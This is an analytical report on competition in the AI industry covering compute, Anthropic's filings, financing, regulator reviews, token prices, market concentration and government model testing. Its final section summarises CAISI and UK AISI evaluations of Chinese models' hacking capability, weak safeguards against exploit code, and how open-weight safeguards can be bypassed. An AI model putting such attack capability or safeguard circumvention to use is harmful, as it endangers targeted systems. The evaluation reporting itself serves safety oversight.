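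Google's chips are becoming a serious alternative. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The third-quarter shipments exceeded all the compute OpenAI was using nine months earlier.

Nvidia also depends on a few buyers. Its five largest customers provided slightly more than half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026. Google and Amazon can threaten to use more of their own chips, so Nvidia's market power probably affects smaller customers most.

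Few of the many cloud computing providers are large. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control 58 per cent of the world's hyperscale data-centre capacity, according to Synergy Research Group figures that CIO Dive reported in late 2025, and Amazon has nearly a third of the public cloud market. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 per cent of customers' spending on cloud infrastructure.

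The hyperscalers' lead is expensive to maintain. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected 2026 capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion. As of June, the five companies' capital spending was on course to exceed what their operations brought in by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Even the richest companies in the industry may therefore have to borrow or draw on their savings.

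### What staying at the frontier costs

Denain and Wu explain that, besides final training runs and failed experiments, developers pay to generate artificial training data and to train models they never release.

OpenAI's spending gives an idea of the full cost of developing frontier models. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and used about half its compute, or roughly $8 billion worth, for research and training. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If the split stayed the same, research and training would take $25 billion, or 25 times the $1 billion that GPT-5's training run may have cost.

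Anthropic has published more about its finances because it plans to sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. The figures below come from the filings, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), except for third-quarter compute, which is Epoch AI's figure.

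| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | nearly $10 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

As Anthropic grew, its compute and infrastructure costs fell relative to its revenue, from about twice revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 per cent a year later, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The share then rose to nearly 60 per cent in the third quarter. Demand had exceeded the capacity Anthropic had under long contracts, so it bought compute at short notice, which it described as significantly more expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) put the cost of this short-term compute at $5 billion,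 about half of the quarter's compute spending.

Anthropic blames the operating loss mainly on this short-term compute. But the quarter also included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations, and without those charges the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The loss is therefore weak evidence that a leading developer can't cover its costs.

Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute and infrastructure, and raised the figure to $900.9 billion on 10 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, less than the amount due, so Anthropic has to keep growing or draw on its reserves. It had $146.6 billion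 in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

Some of the commitments are more binding than others. This table lists the main ones. The minimum cloud payments are from the amended filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Due even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity |
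| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Due even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | The same, except that Anthropic can cancel capacity Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027 |
| Data centres for Anthropic's own use | $125.2 billion | Rent under five-year leases |

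Anthropic can leave the three cloud contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach. Its own customers, however, can stop paying at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) put additional spending outside the stated total at $150 billion to $175 billion.

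The $900 billion figure overstates the cost of entry. The payments run as far as 2045, and much of the capacity will be used to answer customers' prompts, which a developer with few customers doesn't need. But long contracts turn a cost that would rise and fall with sales into a fixed one. They also favour companies that can persuade suppliers they'll still be in business in ten years. A challenger that can't get such a contract has to pay the short-term prices that reduced Anthropic's margins.

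### How suppliers finance their customers

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for compute infrastructure when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. By August 2026, lenders had committed nearly $50 billion in debt for the plan. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how the plan was financed.

Investors led by funds that Apollo manages committed $34.5 billion to a company set up solely to buy racks of Google's processors and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Broadcom must also cover any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

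Broadcom's promise makes borrowing cheaper. Investors accepted 5.75 per cent interest on $24 billion of the debt it supports, but wanted 8.5 per cent on $4.5 billion of debt without that support. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year. The promise is worth less than that, because the supported lenders are also repaid first.

Google plays a similar role for the buildings. Five projects borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies the space to Anthropic. Google protects lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one of the sites, Google got rights to buy shares in the developer in return.

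Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to stop the leading developers from expanding soon. New developers may find it harder to compete, because even if many investors are willing to lend to them, the terms may be much worse without backing from a chip maker or cloud company. Broadcom and Google back Anthropic because they profit when it uses more of their chips, and they have less reason to back a developer that would use another company's chips.

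Suppliers also invest directly. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares under a March 2026 agreement and offered up to $20 billion more, partly on condition that Anthropic meets revenue targets. Amazon bought about $5 billion and offered up to $15 billion, which it releases as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity on Amazon's cloud. Some of the money therefore returns to the investor as payment for compute. The arrangement is not purely circular, because the money pays for physical chips and data centres and Anthropic also receives payments from its customers. A fall in demand could hurt the investor twice, by reducing the value of its Anthropic shares and by leaving Anthropic unable to pay its compute bills.

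### What competition authorities found in the contracts

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission's staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The commission had ordered the five companies to hand over information, but the staff had to protect trade secrets, so they described many terms only generally.

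They found that the cloud companies had acquired large shareholdings and, in some cases, a right to part of the developer's revenue. A developer could also receive part of a cloud company's revenue. OpenAI received 20 per cent of what Microsoft earned from hosting OpenAI's models until the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud, which the staff thought could make switching harder. Anthropic's commitments of this kind are much larger, with minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft totaling $276 billion. But it spreads them over three suppliers and has built software that moves work between different makes of chip.

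Some contracts also contained exclusivity terms, such as limits on using other clouds or selling through them. Those limits have since loosened. OpenAI once had to use Microsoft's cloud exclusively, but it signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026.

Finally, the cloud companies could use the developers' models in their own products and received technical and financial information that other companies couldn't get. The staff warned that this might give them an advantage over competing developers. Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could put their own compute needs first and "gain insight" into its business. Companies list risks in a prospectus whether or not they have occurred, so the warning doesn't show that any supplier has done this. The staff did not conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law.

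Britain's CMA looked at five partnerships. In each case it first asked whether the deal counted as a merger, which requires one company to have gained at least "material influence" over the other's policy and the business to be large enough in Britain.

| Partnership | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024: no power to review | Microsoft had not gained material influence |
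| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024: cleared | Hiring Inflection's team counted as a merger, but Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: no power to review | Anthropic's British business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: no power to review | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: no power to review | Microsoft already had material influence and had not gained control |

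The CMA assessed the effect on competition only in the Inflection case. Companies that cite the other four decisions as approval overstate them, and the CMA warned against reading its decision on Microsoft and OpenAI that way.

The CMA would find it harder to reach the same decision on Amazon again. Anthropic now earns $17 billion a quarter worldwide, so its British sales are probably large enough for a new deal to qualify. The investor might still have too little influence for the deal to be reviewed. Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's holding at 12 per cent and Google's at 14.99 per cent, although each investor can waive its cap. Under its guidance, the CMA may examine any holding of 15 per cent or more for material influence, and smaller ones if other links give the investor a say in the company's decisions.

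In July 2025, a CMA inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud computing. This would let the CMA set rules for how the companies treat customers. It could act on a company's market power without having to find that the company had taken over another.

### Export controls and remote access to chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent them in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access …* (2026).

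Ownership figures don't show this kind of access because Epoch AI credits a rented chip to the company that owns it. China's 5 per cent share therefore leaves out Nvidia chips that Chinese developers rent in other countries. These developers have more compute than the share suggests, and the rule could cut their supply without changing the ownership figures.

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to the overseas chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Business Times article, attributes this forecast to unnamed sources. It describes the worst case, and Moonshot may still get some compute from licensed data centres or Chinese chips.

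The rule is a security measure, but if it leads Moonshot to release open-weight models less often, American developers will face less pressure to keep their prices down.

### Compute, customers and capability

A large share of compute doesn't guarantee a large share of customers. Anthropic had about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. Yet its annualised revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026, while OpenAI's latest figure at that time, from February, was just over $25 billion. The gap is smaller than it looks, partly because the dates differ. Anthropic also counts the full price customers pay through cloud companies, including the part those companies keep, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains.

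Compute is also an imperfect measure of capability. Meta's AI laboratory probably used more compute than SpaceXAI and nearly as much as Anthropic, but Epoch AI described Meta in May 2026 as trying to catch up. The best open-weight models, many of them from Chinese developers with far fewer chips, were only four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Developers can make up for much of a hardware shortage through better research methods and copying.

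More compute can produce a better model that wins customers, but a developer with more customers also needs more compute to serve them. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and much of that growth followed a surge in demand. Data on who has the chips at one point in time can't show whether a developer is pulling ahead because of its compute or buying compute because it has already pulled ahead.

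## Measurements of developers, prices, market shares and capability gaps

In January 2024 the OECD counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding, and by April 2026 it counted 47. Over the same period, the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. These counts show that companies can enter the market, but not how much of it they can win, because a developer with a billion users counts the same as one with a few hundred.

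### The AI Economic Frontier

The OECD's economists also estimate how many developers sell a model that a well-informed customer might choose. They call the best performance available at each price the AI Economic Frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model performs as well for less. They measure performance with an index of common benchmarks and price as the charge per token for cloud use, taking both from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company.

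Suppose three models score 90, 70 and 65 and cost $10, $1 and $2 per million tokens. The first two are on the frontier, but the third isn't because the second scores higher at half the price.

The number of developers that reach this frontier has risen from two to eight in three years. The OECD describes them as a mix of large technology companies and specialised newcomers, from the United States and China. A model usually stays on the frontier for only a few months.

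The economic frontier can include models that are less capable than the best one. In the example, the $1 model is on it despite scoring 20 points less than the best model, so fewer than eight developers may be competing to sell the most capable model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) sorts 67 models into tiers, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in its frontier tier and models from Moonshot, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen in the middle one.

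### How fast prices are falling

Two groups of economists have studied prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one account. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter data with records from Microsoft's cloud. Two of its four authors work at Microsoft and one has a post at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) covers 358 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026.

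All the estimates show a steep fall in prices, but they differ a lot in size.

| Source | What it tracks | Reported fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Price index for text models, adjusted for quality | Nearly 80% from January 2024 to April 2026 | About 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Price of a model with the same capability, speed and other features | 71% a year | 71% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Cheapest model in GPT-4's class | By a factor of 1,000 in two years | About 97% |

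The last figure is the largest because it tracks the lowest price for a level of performance that was impressive in 2023. A customer who always wants the best model saves much less, since closed developers often launch a new version at about the price of the old one. All three estimates use Artificial Analysis's benchmark data, so any flaw in its scores affects them all.

Prices fall mainly because developers release better models. Zhang and colleagues found that list prices changed in only 3.5 per cent of weekly observations, and that the prices of heavily used versions were as likely to rise as to fall. Direct price cuts became more important in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each announced several. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) put the average price American businesses paid in September at $0.68 per million tokens, 41 per cent below the March peak.

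A lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower bill. The OECD points out that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more tokens per task than chatbots. Agents sent 79 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in November 2026, up from 19 per cent in December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026).

### Who enters, and how customers switch

Nearly all the new developers publish open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of developers on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. Of the 85, 75 specialised in open-weight models and 10 in closed ones, and the number of closed developers had not changed since April. Open weights also attract companies that only host models. The number of hosts rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 a year later. At least ten hosts offered each of the 14 most widely available open-weight models, while most closed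 models had a single seller.

Open-weight models cost about 87 per cent less than closed models with the same benchmark score. Even so, their share of tokens on OpenRouter peaked at 45 per cent in August 2025 and fell to 25 per cent by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss differences in capability that customers notice, or that customers worry about privacy and support.

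The leading models change quickly. The ten most-used models of December 2025 accounted for about 60 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the marketplace at some point during the year.

Most business customers spread their use less widely than this turnover suggests. More than half of the firms in the study used a single model in any given month. Most of the others sent over 90 per cent of their tokens to one model, so they seem to have been experimenting with other models rather than relying on several suppliers. But Microsoft's cloud offered few closed models besides OpenAI's at the time, so its records could not show a customer leaving for Anthropic or Google.

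The two studies seem to disagree about where a new model gets its customers. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly replaced older versions of Sonnet. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports more broadly that demand for a new model rarely comes from other developers' models. Zhang and colleagues, however, attribute about four-fifths of a version's first-year loss in market share to rivals' newer models.

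The median leading version's share of OpenRouter's revenue fell by about 96 per cent in its first year, but among versions still on sale after a year, the median version's revenue was only 8 per cent lower. Market growth explains much of the difference, as OpenRouter's total revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year. Rivals could therefore win most of the new business without taking many existing customers. However, older versions also lost share within individual applications, which shows that some customers do switch.

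### Shares of revenue, business use and consumer use

Many published market shares come from companies with a stake in the result. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, surveyed 500 American executives. Aigazine's *Anthropic captures 40% of enterprise LLM market* gives the resulting shares of business use as 40 per cent for Anthropic, 27 for OpenAI, 21 for Google and 8 for Meta. TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) notes that Menlo has invested heavily in Anthropic. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from a16z, another venture capital firm that invests in AI, puts OpenAI first, with about 56 per cent of large companies' spending. The surveys measured different things, and their results also depend on which companies took part.

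*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8 per cent of the businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and 6.3 per cent paid SpaceXAI. Ramp sells corporate cards and bill payment, so it can see what its customers pay. The sample covers more than 85,000 American businesses, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Ramp has no obvious reason to favour one developer, and its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, says he owns no shares in AI companies.

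These percentages are not market shares, because a business can pay more than one developer. Only 56.8 per cent of the businesses paid for any AI product, so at least 28.6 per cent must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026) put that overlap at 16 per cent earlier in the year. Many businesses are adding a second supplier without leaving the first. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) notes that the index counts paying businesses, not how much they spend. One per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers, so the two measures differ greatly.

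A share of total revenue is harder to calculate. In an interview with Excess Returns, *Full Transcript* (2026), the technology analyst Azeem Azhar put spending on AI at an annual rate of $175 billion in June 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $47 billion in May would be about 27 per cent of that. But Azhar's total also includes what developers pay cloud companies for training, so Anthropic's share of model sales alone would be higher.

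The main figures for consumer use come from the developers themselves. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in December 2025, according to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), and 1.2 billion by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, as PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). Someone who opens an app once a month counts towards a monthly total but usually not a weekly one, so the figures don't show how close Gemini is to ChatGPT. They do suggest that consumer use is concentrated among different companies from business use, where Anthropic is much stronger.

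The choice of unit can change the apparent leader even within one marketplace. In the week ending 22 November 2026, Chinese models processed 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, or 53 per cent, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). American developers do much better when measured by spending. Google's models overtook Anthropic's in spending on 30 November for the first time that year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026).

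OpenRouter has a financial interest too, since it takes a fee of about 5 per cent and attracts customers who want to move between models. Its data also leave out ChatGPT and contracts that large companies negotiate directly with developers.

### The HHI under two definitions of the market

In OpenRouter's ranking (2025), xAI has 28.6 per cent of tokens, Google 19.6, Anthropic 13.2 and OpenAI 9.5, with the rest spread over many smaller developers. The HHI, the sum of the squared percentage shares, is about 1,580 if the market is all language models.

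Suppose instead that customers see only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as offering the most capable models. Those three processed 42.3 per cent of the tokens. Google's share of that total was 46.3 per cent, Anthropic's 31.2 and OpenAI's 22.5, so the HHI for this narrow market is about 3,630. Menlo's survey gives a similar result for the narrow market but a very different one for the broad market.

| Market definition | HHI from OpenRouter's 2025 tokens | HHI from Menlo's 2025 survey |
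|---|---|---|
| All language models | About 1,580 | About 2,840 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google only | About 3,630 | About 3,580 |

On OpenRouter's figures, the broad market is moderately concentrated, but the narrow market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is twice the American threshold for high concentration. Adding xAI to the narrow market would lower its HHI to about 2,920. The ranking lists 5.5 per cent of tokens under OpenRouter's own name, and some of these may belong to test versions that other developers run under a false name. If they were all xAI's, the broad market's HHI would be about 315 points higher.

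Later figures give only upper or lower limits on the HHI, but these are further apart. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers had 23 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). However the four divided that share, they would add at most 529 points to an HHI covering all models. If their closed models were treated as a separate market, its HHI would be at least 2,500.

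Business spending is more concentrated than token use. In October 2026, Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and OpenAI's Sol and Astra accounted for 69.5 per cent of model spending on Ramp. Ramp classes these four as its frontier tier. With only two sellers, that tier has an HHI of at least 5,000. The two companies contribute at least 2,400 points to the HHI for all model spending on Ramp, enough to make the broader market highly concentrated.

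A competition authority would choose between the definitions by asking whether a small increase in the price of the best models, say 5 per cent, would make enough customers switch to cheaper models to render the increase unprofitable. If so, the cheaper models belong in the market. Zhang and colleagues' main estimate implies that the median version loses only about 0.7 per cent of its share when its price rises by 1 per cent, which favours a narrow market. They warn that this probably understates how strongly customers react, because expensive models may have advantages that the data don't capture.

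HHI figures for AI also circulate on machine-written websites. Without a defined market and the shares behind them, those figures are unsupported.

### Why entry, falling prices and a concentrated top tier can coexist

The ten best-selling model versions took 88 per cent of paid revenue on OpenRouter in the median week, even though dozens of developers were selling models there and prices were falling fast. Zhang and colleagues attribute this concentration to the fact that a model's value depends on how it compares with its rivals. They estimate that an advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a version's share by about 15. Most of the money therefore goes to the few best models. When a better model arrives at a similar price, customers get more for their money and older models lose share, so the competition that lowers prices also keeps revenue concentrated.

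A leading version's share of revenue halves within 12 weeks of its launch period. A developer's lead lasts longer because its data, methods and research tools carry over to the next version. Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that a lead in capability takes about 12 to 17 months to halve. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 per cent of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three-quarters of that share in four weeks, but the fall began when Anthropic released the model's successor. Frequent changes in the leading model are therefore weak evidence that the leading developers are losing their lead.

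Sutton's theory of research spending helps in judging how lasting this could be. It holds that a market has room for only a few firms if customers respond strongly to such spending. If an advantage of one standard deviation multiplies market share by 15, an advantage of a quarter of a standard deviation doubles it. So if doubling a developer's research budget improves its model by more than a quarter of a standard deviation, its share rises faster than its spending, and Sutton's limit on the number of developers applies. The 15-fold estimate comes from customers who can switch easily, so it may overstate the effect elsewhere.

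New developers mostly compete for less demanding work. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that closed models tend to get high-value tasks and open-weight models high-volume, lower-value ones. *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that open-weight models get about 1 per cent of AI spending on Ramp, excluding models that businesses run themselves. Kharazian compares them to low-cost airlines, which can have few passengers on a route and still limit what larger carriers charge there. A developer with a small market share can therefore have a large effect on prices that neither its revenue nor the HHI reflects.

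### The gap between closed and open-weight models

The capability gap between open-weight and closed models can be measured in months or in benchmark points. The gap in months is how long ago a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. The gap in points is the difference between the best open-weight and closed scores on the same day. The gap in points can change while the gap in months stays the same. If the best closed models gain 2 points a month, an open-weight model four months behind trails by 8 points. If progress speeds up to 5 points a month, the same four months become 20 points.

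Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the gap was four months, shorter than the six months that Goldstein and Salib reported, though the two estimates may not be based on the same models or tests. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites research finding that in mid-2025 open-weight models reached about 90 per cent of closed models' performance, at an average price of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models.

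Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. It passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent. Ergo cost a tenth as much to use, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Companies may choose tests that suit their own models, so Ergo's 20-point deficit on Amazon's test is more believable.

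Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October, beat Ergo on two coding tests, so the gap between the best open-weight and closed models may be smaller than 20 points. Mistral also published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 that month, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Parameter count is a poor measure of capability, so Large 4's size doesn't show how far it trails the leading closed models.

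The gap also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading version's share of programming work halves in about nine weeks, while its share of role-play takes about seven months to halve and its share of translation doesn't fall. A model four months behind the frontier may therefore be a poor choice for hard programming but a good one for simple translation.

### Unreleased models

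All these measurements compare only models that outsiders can buy or download. Benchmarking companies can't score models they can't access, and models that aren't on sale have no market share.

Developers finish models some time before they release them, and the US review of covered frontier models can add weeks to the wait. During that time, the developer can use the model in its own research. A few unreleased models appear in public under false names. Demirer and colleagues mention Optimus Alpha, a model on OpenRouter that turned out to be OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

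A closed developer's lead in finished models is the gap between the public releases, plus the time the closed developer held its model before release, minus the time the open-weight developer held its model. For example, if an open-weight model matches a closed one released four months earlier, and the closed developer held its model for three months while the open-weight developer held its model for one, the lead is six months.

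Public data understate closed developers' lead over their open-weight rivals whenever the closed developers wait longer to release their models. The error grows if security reviews delay the most capable models further, and the gap in public data could appear to shrink while the real gap widens. CAISI and UK AISI can measure part of this hidden lead, but competition authorities and customers can use the measurements only if the testers share them.

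## What government testers have published and what they have withheld

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but had published reports on only about five. Its last report on an American model dates from December 2024, and all its reports since then have been on Chinese models. Its counterpart, UK AISI, has published results for named American models.

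### The testing agreements

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The institute and UK AISI first jointly evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025) records, and then OpenAI's o1. Both times, they tested the model before its release and published a report soon afterwards, so early access did not require permanent secrecy.

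The agreements didn't guarantee such reports, as the Congressional Research Service noted, so the institute could stop publishing without breaking them.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the institute into CAISI and made it "industry's primary point of contact" in the government, as NIST (2025) told its advisers. Its new mandate put national security first. The mandate covers risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, and the use of foreign AI systems, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. By March 2026 CAISI had five focus areas, according to NIST (2026). They included spreading American AI, protecting it from adversaries and tracking competition with China, but not informing the public about the risks of American models.

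NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had renegotiated the older ones to match Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, President Trump's 2025 strategy for AI. The agreements cover tests before and after release. NIST listed information-sharing and voluntary product improvements among their purposes, but not publication. Experts from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The findings can therefore reach developers and officials, but NIST did not explain what a developer may keep confidential.

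### Evaluations completed and evaluations published

The figure of more than 40 evaluations comes from the same announcement. NIST did not claim to have published them all, and later accounts that say it did are wrong.

The table below lists the reports that CAISI and its predecessor have published on particular models. It draws mainly on NIST's list of the centre's news as of early December 2026.

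| Model | Developer | Country | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with UK AISI) | Anthropic | United States | November 2024 |
| o1 (with UK AISI) | OpenAI | United States | December 2024 |
| Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek | China | September 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | China | Tested in November 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China | May 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China | July 2026 |
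| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Moonshot | China | July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | After the model's release in August 2026 |

Two of the eight concern American models and six concern Chinese ones. Five came out before NIST announced the total, so the published share is about one in eight. This figure is rough because the DeepSeek report of September 2025 covered several models, and CAISI may have counted each separately. NIST's list also has gaps, since it omits the announcement of the May agreements. But CAISI would need to have published about 15 more evaluations for the share to reach half.

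The published record can't show whether an unpublished evaluation was excellent or poor. CAISI's staff are a reason to expect good work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the agency is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. But even strong staff can run a weak test if they have too little time or access. Transformer also reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's most advanced model days before the government forced the model offline in June 2026. Outsiders know almost nothing else about that test, and they don't know whether its results supported the government's decision.

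### What the reports on Chinese models contain

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) runs to 21 pages, with appendices on methods. CAISI combines a model's results on many tasks into one score, and each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has even odds of solving a task, a model scoring 400 points higher has about a 91 per cent chance.

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. CAISI found it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That puts it six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. Both gaps are measured from the American models' public release, so they leave out the lead in unreleased models.

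NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported mixed findings on safety. The model's safeguards let it help write code that exploits security flaws, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards on the American models CAISI used for comparison. However, GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models. NIST added that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

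NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. The testers used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, and measured how far the model got towards taking control through each one. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

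They also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and between 28 and 29 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models in earlier tests had managed six and seven.

NIST disclosed the limits of these tests. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. Kimi K3's overall hacking score came from a single set of tasks, which makes it less certain than the other models' scores. Readers can adjust their confidence in a published result for weaknesses like these, but they have to trust that the officials who received an unpublished result did the same.

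The Kimi K3 report also includes American models for comparison, tested with their system-level safeguards switched off. But the written findings give an average for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. A bank choosing between two American models would learn that both are probably better at hacking than Kimi K3, but not which is better or whose safeguards are easier to get past.

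CAISI has practical reasons to publish more about Chinese models. It can test public models without an agreement with the developer, and open weights leave less to keep confidential. The AI Action Plan also directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, as NIST explained when it released the DeepSeek report in September 2025. The centre's current remit, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes assessing the capabilities of both American and adversaries' systems, but it mentions looking for hidden malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems.

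The public record is therefore one-sided. The reports on Chinese models describe those models' weaknesses in detail and present American models mostly as a standard that the Chinese ones fail to meet. They also contain favourable findings. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called that model the most capable from a Chinese developer at its release. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, CAISI later said the same of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but placed it about eight months behind the American frontier.

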